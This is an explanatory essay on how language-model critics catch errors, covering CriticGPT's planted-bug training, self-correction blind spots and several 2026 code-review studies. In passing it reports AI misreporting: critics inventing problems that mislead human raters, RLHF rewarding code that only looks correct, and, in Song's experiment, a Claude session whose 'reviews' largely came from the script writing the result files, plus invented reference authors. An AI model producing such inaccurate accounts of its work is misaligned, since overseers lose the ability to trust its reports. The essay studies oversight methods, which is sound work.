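# Which errors language models can catch when they review work, and which need context, intent or experience

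## What a critic compares the work with, and five kinds of error

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes text in reply to text. People use these models to write letters, summaries and program code, and also to check such work, including work that another model wrote. A model that checks work is a *critic*, and the model that produced the work is the *author model*. The critic may be the same model as the author model, started afresh with different instructions. Using critics is attractive because models write faster than people can read. How well a critic can replace a careful human reader depends a good deal on the kind of error.

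The critic usually receives the work and the request that the author worked from. Sometimes it also gets documents, such as a specification or a patient's record, or tools, such as a way to run code or search the web. It typically returns a list of alleged faults with a place and a reason for each, though some set-ups ask only for a verdict or a score. The list can be empty, and often should be. Anything else the critic uses comes from its training. If someone explained the purpose of the work in a meeting, the critic doesn't have that explanation unless somebody writes it down for it.

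An error, on this view, is a mismatch between the work and something it should agree with, and errors can be sorted by what that something is. An *internal error* is a conflict within the work itself, such as broken syntax, a contradiction, or a step that does not follow. A *knowledge error* conflicts with publicly recorded facts. A *context error* conflicts with facts about the particular setting, which may be recorded only in one office's files or known only to a colleague. In an *intent error*, the work does what the request literally says but not what the requester wanted. A *judgement error* is a wrong estimate of what matters or of how people and things will behave. People learn to avoid judgement errors through practice, partly by gaining tacit knowledge, which they use without having put it into words.

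This is a working classification and its edges blur. One small program is enough to show both the kinds and the blurring.

### A late-fee program with five faults

Suppose a librarian asks a model for a program that charges borrowers for late books, and the model writes this. Each date has a year, a month and a day.

```
# 25 cents for each day after the due date.
# A book returned on the due date costs nothing.

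MONTHS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

def day_number(year, month, day):
    return 365 * year + sum(MONTHS[:month - 1]) + day

def late_fee(due, returned):
    days = day_number(*returned) - day_number(*due) + 1
    return max(days, 0) * 0.25    # goes to the ledger

def may_borrow(unpaid):
    return unpaid == 0
```

The program turns each date into a running day count, subtracts one count from the other and multiplies the result by 25 cents. The "+ 1" at the end of the subtraction is the internal error. According to the comment at the top, a book returned on its due date costs nothing, but the code counts it as one day late and charges 25 cents. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. A reader can spot it from the page alone because the line contradicts the comment.

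The list of month lengths gives February 28 days in every year. Nothing else in the program contradicts that, so a reader has to know about leap years to catch the mistake, which makes it a knowledge error. The program's off-by-one error can also mask it. A book due on 28 February 2028 and returned on 1 March is two days late. The program misses the 29th and counts one day, but the off-by-one error adds another, so the fee is correct. A tester who tried those dates would see the right fee, and fixing only the off-by-one error would then make it wrong.

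The program outputs the fee in dollars, but suppose this library's ledger stores whole cents. A five-dollar fee is then sent as the number 5 and recorded as five cents. Either unit is a reasonable choice, and a critic can't tell from the code or from general knowledge of accounting which one this library uses, so the fault is a context error.

The program also has an error of intent. It charges late fees, as the librarian asked, but she wanted the fees so that people would return their books. The program calculates a fee only when a book is returned, and the fee grows without limit, so a novel 120 days overdue costs about thirty dollars to return and nothing to keep. The library collects money from people who are a day or two late and gives people who are very late a reason to keep their books.

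The last two lines suspend the card of anyone who owes anything, even a quarter. Suppose the librarian has considered this rule and likes it. Someone with ten years' experience at the desk might still advise against it, having seen that people who lose their card over a small debt are embarrassed and stop coming. The example assumes that people will react this way. In a real library that prediction could be wrong, and two experienced librarians could disagree about it, as is typical with judgement errors.

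An error's label depends on both the defect and the material the critic has, so small changes in that material can move these faults from one kind to another. Without the comment at the top, the "+ 1" could be this library's policy of charging for the due date, which only someone at the library could confirm. With the ledger's manual attached, the wrong unit would be a plain contradiction between two documents. If the librarian had written that she mainly wanted her books back, the fee would conflict with her request. A published study of fines and attendance would bring the problem of the blocked cards at least partly within public knowledge.

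### Slips, mistakes and the right product

People who study human error and people who build software made similar distinctions long before language models existed. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. A slip or lapse occurs when someone has a sound plan but doesn't carry it out as intended, and a mistake occurs when someone follows an inadequate plan. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of the intended 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who fails to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, because they don't know the disease requires it, has made a mistake that better concentration would not prevent.

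Reason also thought the two differ in how easily people notice them. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he calls mistakes "much harder to detect", because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been. Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may argue about them even after detection. In the late-fee program, anyone who saw the extra day would agree that it was an error, but people could argue at length about the rule on blocked cards.

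Reason's categories do not match the five kinds neatly, though. He classified errors by what went on in the mind of the person who made them, which a critic mostly cannot know and does not need to. The tenfold overdose is a slip by his account, but a pharmacist catches it by knowing the usual dose, so for a reviewer it is a knowledge error. Reason remarks that "different taxonomies serve different purposes", and the five kinds sort errors by what a reviewer would need in order to see them.

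Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American contractor TRW, came closer to that question. He separated two checks on software, verification and validation. In the wording of GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, which cites Boehm's work of 1984, verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?" The two need different things to compare with. As Pezze and Young explain it, verification checks descriptions of a system against one another and against the code, while validation checks the system against what people actually need. (The vocabulary is not settled. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, warns that it is often confusing, and himself uses "validation" for a check against written requirements at the end of development.)

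Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project whose programmers did "a beautiful job" of structured programming, but nobody had put enough effort into defining what the system was for. The system was more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced. Another well-structured system, meant to respond in real time, was too slow for its user's actual workload. In the terms used above, the order system had an intent error and the real-time system had a context error. A reviewer who read only the code could have thought both systems were good.

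Boehm's remedy was to write more down. His *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983) gives "Accuracy shall be sufficient to support mission planning" as a requirement that nobody can test, whereas a tester can measure whether a position is within 50 feet along the orbit and 20 feet off it. Without a good specification, he wrote, there is "nothing to test against". But a specification can also be wrong. Collofello reports an argument by the computer scientist William Howden that no absolute proof of correctness exists, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. If the specification does not reflect what the user expects, a product proved to match it will contain the same misunderstanding.

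### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and comparing the output with what it should have been. Testers call whatever supplies the correct answer an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "oracle" to Howden's 1978 work.

A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program does, so a tester can recognise one without a specification or any knowledge of the field. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. Even this judgement can depend on context, because, as they point out, crashing may be the desired behaviour in a system designed to find crashes. For subtler faults, testers use a formal specification, an older version of the program or its documentation.

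There are also partial oracles, which catch some errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing, for example, uses known relations between outputs. If a book is three days late, moving both of its dates forward by a week on a real calendar should leave the fee unchanged. The late-fee program charges a dollar for a book due on 20 February 2028 and returned on the 23rd. When both dates are moved forward seven days, to 27 February and 1 March, it charges 75 cents. The tester can find the leap-year error from this difference without working out the correct fee for either book. The test doesn't catch the off-by-one error, because that error adds a day to both results.

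When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to decide, drawing on what Barr and colleagues list as informal specifications, expectations, norms and domain-specific information. That list covers much of what a critic lacks when it misses errors of context and intent. Researchers have also studied this case less. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues sorted, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 56 with how to handle the lack of an automatic oracle. These counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but they suggest where researchers found it easiest to make progress.

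A human reviewer without context is in much the same position as a model without it. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pastore and others asked an online crowd to judge whether outputs were correct. The approach was feasible, but the crowd needed enough documentation of the code to judge correctly.

### Recall, precision and planted errors

Measuring how good a critic is requires two different counts. Suppose 20 out of 100 pieces of work are faulty. A critic flags 30 of the 100, and 15 of those flags are right.

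| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of the real errors that the critic reports, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are real errors, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. The other 15 reports are *false alarms*. Either figure alone can mislead. A critic that flagged all 100 pieces would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, but someone would still have to read every piece to find the errors.

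Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same critic reviews 1,000 pieces of work, including the same 20 faulty ones. If it still finds 15 of them and raises false alarms on the same proportion of sound work (15 in 80), it will raise about 184 false alarms, and its precision will fall to roughly 7.5%. The critic is no worse than before, but the person reading its reports may think it is. Reason observes that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

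Recall also depends on whether one counts faulty pieces of work or individual errors. If a critic reviews the late-fee program and reports only the extra day, it has correctly flagged the one faulty piece of work but found only one of its five errors. Its recall is 100% on the first count and 20% on the second.

Barr and colleagues define a stricter pair of terms for oracles. D(a) means that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and G(a) means that *a* is truly correct. The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it never accepts anything wrong, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it never rejects anything right. A sound critic would have perfect recall, and a complete one would raise no false alarms. Test oracles cannot in general be both. According to the survey, nobody can know G, the ground truth, except in the most trivial cases.

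Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing the total number of errors, including those that everyone missed. One solution is to use work whose errors are already known. Boehm reports a comparison by Howden of methods for finding 28 known errors in a set of programs. Path testing, which runs different routes through a program, found 18 of them, a recall of 64%, and interface analysis found two. The other solution is to put errors into work that seems sound. The experimenter then knows where each of these *planted errors* is and what a correct report would say.

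Planting errors also causes problems. The work may already contain errors that nobody planted, and if a critic reports one, it will be counted as a false alarm unless someone checks. Experimenters also tend to plant an error in a large share of the items, which inflates precision for the reason shown in the arithmetic above.

The most serious problem with planted errors is that they may be the wrong kind. Boehm reported in 1983, using results from TRW and IBM, that requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors on large projects. On one command-and-control system, ten types of user-interface error came from design and two from coding, while eight types of computation error came from design and twenty from coding. Those numbers are over forty years old and describe software that people wrote by hand, so the proportions may well differ for work by a language model. But an experimenter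 who plants only small computation faults will learn little about how well a critic handles other kinds of error. Reason expected omissions to be the most common human error, and an omission leaves no faulty line for a critic to point at. An experimenter can add "+ 1" to the late-fee program in a few seconds, but planting its intent error would mean inventing a librarian, deciding what she wanted, and writing her request so that a competent author could miss it.

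## Bugs planted in short programs: OpenAI's CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that they had trained a version of GPT-4, which they named CriticGPT, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. The experiment relied heavily on planted errors.

The project addressed a weakness in how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to a request, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If they overlook a bug, they reward code that only looks right. OpenAI expected this problem to get worse, since better models make subtler mistakes, and it wanted a critic that would show its raters what they had missed.

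### Training the critic

The requests and answers came from OpenAI's own training pipeline, and the researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python. A paid contractor edited a subtle bug into one of these answers, then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had just caught it in someone else's code. The researchers call this step tampering.

To keep contractors from planting easy bugs, McAleese and colleagues required them to check that an existing critic missed each new bug in at least one of three tries. They did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice, so some of the bugs were hard for ChatGPT and others for an early CriticGPT.

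Next, the same contractor ranked four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one that came from the contractor's own notes on the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several points, such as whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems.

Someone who has planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and they agreed much more often when they had one. Critics that the team trained without any tampered code did much worse, probably because the rankings made without a known bug were so inconsistent.

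The rest of the training resembled ChatGPT's. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the contractors' rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

### Completeness against false alarms

A critique that lists ten problems is more likely to include the real bug than one that lists two, but it is also more likely to include an invented one. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning alone produced a critic that raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT, but its critiques could also be less complete.

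The researchers therefore added a search at answer time, so that they could choose the balance without retraining the model. Each of CriticGPT's comments begins with a quotation from the code. The search forces the model to start a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of those to start another quotation. Over four rounds this produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

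score from the reward model + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes four and scores 0.6 because two of its complaints look doubtful. With a length modifier of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique wins, 1.2 to 1.0. With 0.3, the long one wins, 1.8 to 1.6. The researchers tried four settings and mostly used one that produced four quoted passages per critique on average. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting separate training data for each one, which cost too much.

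In one condition, the contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though more than critiques the contractors wrote alone.

### What the critic caught

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques of this code to the contractors' in more than 80% of comparisons. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item, and could run the code and look things up.

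The researchers also tested errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these to human ones in 63% of cases. (OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same 63% for a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT. The paper reports both, at 62.8% and 62.7%.) An earlier rater had already noticed each of these errors, so the sample left out the kinds that people tend to miss. The errors were also less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to catch, which may partly explain why CriticGPT's lead was smaller.

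McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why the contractors had done worse. They thought the main reason was that contractors working without a model made fewer comments. The second was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some of the bugs. The first reason has more to do with thoroughness than with skill, and fatigue doesn't limit how many problems a model lists. The second concerns knowledge errors, where a model trained on a lot of public text has an obvious advantage. The researchers added that some people could surely outperform the models of the time.

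CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The team ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

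The gap is large, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, and those reviewers had just read an argument against the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes lead its trainers into mistakes, so some of the 24% may come from reviewers who lowered their rating because of a problem that wasn't there.

In one test of internal errors, critiques did not significantly help contractors, even though the errors were entirely on the page. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. The team had sampled a great many answers to find wrong solutions that could fool a person, and a single critique from an early critic, without the search, couldn't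 find the faults in them.

### Which errors the design could test

CriticGPT worked on short texts. In its training data, 95 per cent of the answers were no longer than about 660 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or perhaps a page or two of code. No task involved several files, and the critic could not look around a larger project. OpenAI notes that the work dealt with errors a critic can point to in one place, while real mistakes can be spread over many parts of an answer.

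Planting the bugs narrowed the range of errors further, because contractors had only the request and the answer. They could plant something like the late-fee program's extra day or missing leap years, but not its mismatch with the library's ledger. To plant an intent error, a contractor would have had to guess at the user's purpose, and anyone grading the critiques would have had to guess too.

So the result provides very little evidence about whether models can catch context errors. The human comparison doesn't help, because the experienced programmers the model beat were contractors who knew no more about the project than it did. A colleague of the person who asked for the code might have done better than both, but the experiment didn't include one.

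The researchers compared planted errors with natural ones and found that, before they added the search, CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. This is indirect evidence that training a critic on small, localised bugs may make it worse at mentioning other problems.

In one published example, one of CriticGPT's criticisms rested on a guess about the user's intent. The user had asked for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that this check would also allow files in similarly named folders, such as "/safedir-old/notes.txt". It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, since users might need to write to them. The user hadn't mentioned writing, so only the user could say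 whether this second criticism was useful.

Planting bugs has become easier since then, though the bugs are not necessarily more varied. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) used 13 automatic operators to inject 100 bugs into eight code templates. The operators make small changes that introduce problems such as off-by-one errors, wrong comparisons and missing checks. A program that inserts bugs has even less information than a contractor about what the user wants the code to do.

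### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

CriticGPT grew out of earlier work at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short stories and articles. They also used planted errors, asking some human writers to produce summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and raters who saw model critiques found it 45% of the time. The summaries' writers accepted a similar share of the raters' criticisms as valid in both cases, 73% without model critiques and 71% with them.

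The more lasting contribution was a way to compare three abilities of the same model: producing an answer, recognising whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. For example, the model might write two summaries of the same story. The average quality of its summaries measures its ability to produce. To measure recognition, the researchers have the model score how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and keep the one it rates less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they have the model critique each summary and a person judge how valid and severe each critique is, then keep the summary with the milder critique. This puts all three abilities on the same scale, summary quality.

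If choosing summaries by the model's score gives better results than choosing them by its critiques, the score reflects something the critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found this gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but critiques were the better guide for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap for summaries did not narrow in larger models. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in critiques.

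They point out a weakness in that reading. A model might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be poor, without having noticed any flaw in the one at hand. McAleese and colleagues also got a different result with code. They trained separate models to say whether someone had tampered with a program, then took the tenth of cases in which the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. Critics that had to name a fault often found bugs that the model giving only a verdict had misjudged, so the verdict was a poor measure of what a model could find.

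Both projects depend on flaws that someone can state. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not help when a model cannot put into words what is wrong. This is a particular problem for judgement errors, which people often recognise through tacit knowledge.

### Code reviewers in daily use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT's successor is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had trained the GPT-5-Codex model specifically for code review, and that the reviewer can search the whole project and run the code and its tests.

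The trade between completeness and false alarms is still there, and OpenAI chose to give up some recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will stop using a noisy reviewer, so a finding is worth showing only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug early saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm damages the programmer's trust by the equivalent of another twenty minutes. A finding with an even chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so the reviewer should report it. At a 30% chance, the value is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. Some reviewers may now report too little. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found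 in a test on real vulnerabilities that OpenAI's Codex Security set-up lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it abstained from reporting anything.

More information can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms. When GPT-5 saw only the lines a programmer had changed, it made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Some errors that look careless evidently happen because the model can't see the rest of the project.

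It is harder to tell a reviewer what the code is for. Trębacz and colleagues attribute some false alarms to misreadings of what the user intended. This is partly why they keep the deployed reviewer separate from the checkers they use in training. A training checker can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to infer what the developer wanted, while a deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification. Codex does compare a change with its stated purpose, which helps when the author has given one.

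The companies' own figures show that programmers act on much of what these reviewers report. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check one another's findings before reporting them. The system found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It once flagged a single changed line that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

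Cursor, which makes a code editor, measures the share of a reviewer's comments that the author has addressed by the time the change is merged. Using a language model as the judge on public projects, it found rates of 78% for its own reviewer, Bugbot, and 45% for Codex. Cursor develops Bugbot by keeping changes that raise this rate, so we would expect Bugbot to score well. But Cursor reports that over an earlier series of experiments, the rate rose from 52% to over 70% while the number of bugs flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the improvement didn't come just from flagging fewer bugs.

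None of these figures measures recall, and they only approximate precision, because a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion to get the change through or ignore a real bug for lack of time. An engineer who skips over a finding also probably won't bother to mark it as incorrect.

Some newer trained critics advise on strategy instead of looking for individual bugs. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small models to give larger coding agents this kind of advice while they work, and raised the share of tasks the agents solved by 5.6% to 16.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The paper found that one important choice was to train on high-level advice alone.

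Independent tests do measure recall. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of a set of bugs that people had confirmed in open-source projects. Current models also still report a disproportionate share of the sort of bug that OpenAI's contractors planted. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), coding agents searched whole projects for bugs. Local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings, but only 10% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Failures to handle some kind of input that the code was supposed to support made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixed bugs.

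## A model reviewing its own work: errors it names only when asked

Many companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, and about 47% said their companies do this, according to Inc. Russia.

A model reviewing its own work could miss errors for two reasons. It may be slow to find fault with something it has just written, or it may read its own work as critically as anyone else's and still miss an error because nothing in the text indicates it. Giving the work to a fresh copy of the model might fix the first problem but would do little about the second. Research on self-correction has mostly examined the first. Two tests from 2026 provide more evidence about the second, though both have serious weaknesses.

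### The self-correction blind spot

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and found no study in which simply prompting a model to criticise itself had worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. It also worked after large-scale extra training and on a few tasks that suited it.

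A model that leaves a mistake standing may not know any better, or it may know better and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, the experimenter writes it into the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui then compares how often the model ends up with the right answer:

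blind spot = 1 − (share right when the mistake is in the model's reply ÷ share right when it is in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models. Some mistakes were faulty steps in long calculations, but others were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, which any of these models could correct when a user made it. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that Tsui could test this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

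Tsui traces the effect to the example answers that developers use in training. Most are polished, and nobody in them changes course halfway. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, with no further training. The word hints that something may be wrong without saying what. (The measure uses only wrong answers, so it can't show whether "Wait" also talks models out of right ones.)

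All 14 models were older models that answer straight away. Reasoning models, which write out long working first, learn from very different examples. In two collections of their output, the typical example contained 30 correction words in one and 170 in the other. When they find a mistake in their own reply, several reasoning models most often begin with a correction word. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models behave.

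Even for the older models, the blind spot explains only a small part of what they missed. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, no matter who seemed to have made them.

### The same work in a fresh session

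In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews its work better when it cannot see how it produced that work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each: a wrong fact, an inconsistency, something that would not work in the intended setting, a passage readers would misunderstand, and an omission.

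One of the programs counted working days. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday, so Saturday is 5 and Sunday is 6. The planted error made the program skip only days numbered 6 or higher, so it counted Saturdays as working days. Song classed this as a factual error.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed all 30 items in four ways, three times each. It reviewed them in the session where it had written them, and then a second time in that session with its first review in view. It also reviewed them in fresh sessions, some of which included the original request while others had only the finished work. The second version of Song's paper gives these shares of the planted errors found:

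| Review | Wrong fact | Inconsistency | Wrong for the setting | Misleading to readers | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 48% | 37% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| Fresh session, work and request | 41% | 31% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Same session, first review | 50% | 35% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Same session, second review | 40% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 14% |

The columns differ from each other much more than the rows do. Under every condition, the model found at least 40% of the wrong facts and nearly a third of the inconsistencies, but at most a fifth of any other type of error. The 13% represents only about 12 errors found in 90 attempts, three for each of 30 errors, so the gap between 13% and 18% could easily be luck.

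The figure for errors of setting was low even though the prompt for the fresh sessions asked specifically whether the work would function correctly in its intended environment. The model was given only the finished work, so it had to infer what that environment was. Adding the original request did not help. Song suspects that any information about how the work was produced biases the reviewer, but the reason may be simpler. A request helps with errors of setting only if it describes the setting, and people often leave that out.

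Some of the difference between types may come from the way Song counted hits. A program scored each finding by how close it was to a planted error, how many words it shared with Song's description of that error, and whether it named the right type. Wrong names and numbers are easy to match this way, but the program may have missed more of the correct findings about the setting, which can be worded in many ways, and about omissions, which have no line of their own. It may also have missed some matches in the fresh sessions because those reviews were in English and Song's descriptions were in Korean. But language can't explain the whole pattern, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and did best and worst on much the same types.

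In the first version of the paper, Song reported that reviews in a fresh session beat all three alternatives. In the second version, Song withdrew all of these claims except the advantage over a second review in the original session. Reviews in a fresh session with only the work found 27.1% of the planted errors with a precision of 31.5%, while first reviews in the original session found 28.3% with a precision of 26.2%. The difference in overall score is not statistically significant.

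The change resulted from a problem with the records. Claude's session had transcribed the reviews into result files, and nobody had kept the raw output. In one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song could not confirm that they were genuine reviews and excluded the run. All three comparisons would have been significant with that run included. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified. The paper has one author, tests one model, and has no human reviewers for comparison.

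These data do not show a clear gap between fresh sessions and the original session, though Tsui's results might suggest there would be one. Claude Opus 4.6 may no longer have much of a blind spot, or the experiment may have been too noisy to detect it. Either way, separating the reviewer from the author did not make errors of setting easy to find.

An incident with the paper itself points to something that may matter more. Song had a fresh session review the draft, and it found 15 errors. A later session, which Song set to check the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries, all of which the earlier reviewer had passed over. Song credits the fresh context, but both reviewers had that. The later one also had a narrower job. (The first version still attributed two figures to Tsui that Song later withdrew, because they do not appear in Tsui's paper.)

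### A thousand clients that all come back at once

A *pointed question*, such as a request to check the references, names the kind of failure to look for. In *The Bug That Shipped*, a March 2026 blog post with no outside review, the pseudonymous programmer KatanaLarp measured how much difference such questions make to code review.

The test used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Codex-5.3 and GLM-5, all with extended reasoning on. Each model wrote code for ten common tasks in which a well-known failure tends to appear only when the code is in real use. It then reviewed its code in the same session. Over more than 3,000 trials, the models caught the critical deployment failures about 13% of the time in general reviews. When KatanaLarp asked what could break, they described the failure every time.

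In one task, the models wrote a function that contacts another company's server, for instance to take a payment, and retries if the server fails. The newsletter edition, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, prints a version that makes three attempts, waiting one second after the first failure and two seconds after the second. Doubling the wait is a standard way to give a failing server time to recover.

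Suppose the payment server fails for a moment, and 1,000 clients (programs that use it) all fail at that instant. The server recovers almost at once. It can now handle 200 requests in any tenth of a second, and it turns away the rest. The clients then behave as follows:

1. All 1,000 wait exactly one second and try again together. The server handles 200 and turns away 800.
2. Those 800 wait exactly two seconds and return together. The server handles another 200.
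3. The remaining 600 have used up their three attempts and give up, although the server has been idle for nearly the whole time.

Programmers call this a thundering herd. They fix it by adding jitter, which makes each wait slightly random. If each client's first wait is between half a second and a second and a half, the 1,000 requests spread out over a full second. About 100 arrive in each tenth of a second, and the server can handle them all on the first retry.

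When the models reviewed this function, they typically called the logic sound. They mentioned the missing jitter between 4% of the time (Opus 4.6) and 63% of the time (Codex-5.3). But when KatanaLarp asked what would happen if 1,000 clients hit the function at the same time, every model explained the problem and recommended jitter.

Another task was to write a scheduler, a program that runs jobs such as sending a daily email. The models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from interfering with each other, but the lock works only inside one running copy. Companies often run several copies of a service to share the load, and then each copy sends the email or charges the customer. In general reviews, four of the five models never mentioned this problem, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. All five explained it when KatanaLarp asked about two copies.

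KatanaLarp found that models caught fewer failures the further the cause lay from the code. Adding jitter takes one changed line, but fixing the scheduler requires some way to coordinate the copies from outside. No model was best on every task. Opus 4.6 did worst on the retry function but caught 99% of the problems with parallel threads, while Codex-5.3 did best on the retry function but worst on another task.

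### What the question adds

KatanaLarp concludes that the models had the knowledge but did not mention it. That would fit what Saunders and colleagues saw in 2022, when models seemed to detect flaws in summaries but left them out of their critiques. The post also rules out missing context as the cause, because the models reviewed their code in the same session where they wrote it.

But by KatanaLarp's account, the models were asked only for a retry function, a scheduler and an export function, and nothing in the post suggests that anyone told them how the code would be used. The scheduler works correctly if only one copy ever runs. KatanaLarp grants that a side project with ten users would not run into these problems. A review that left them out would have been fine for that project's owner. The pointed question mentions 1,000 clients or two copies, so at least some of the jump from 13% to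 100% may come from new information about how the code will be used, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

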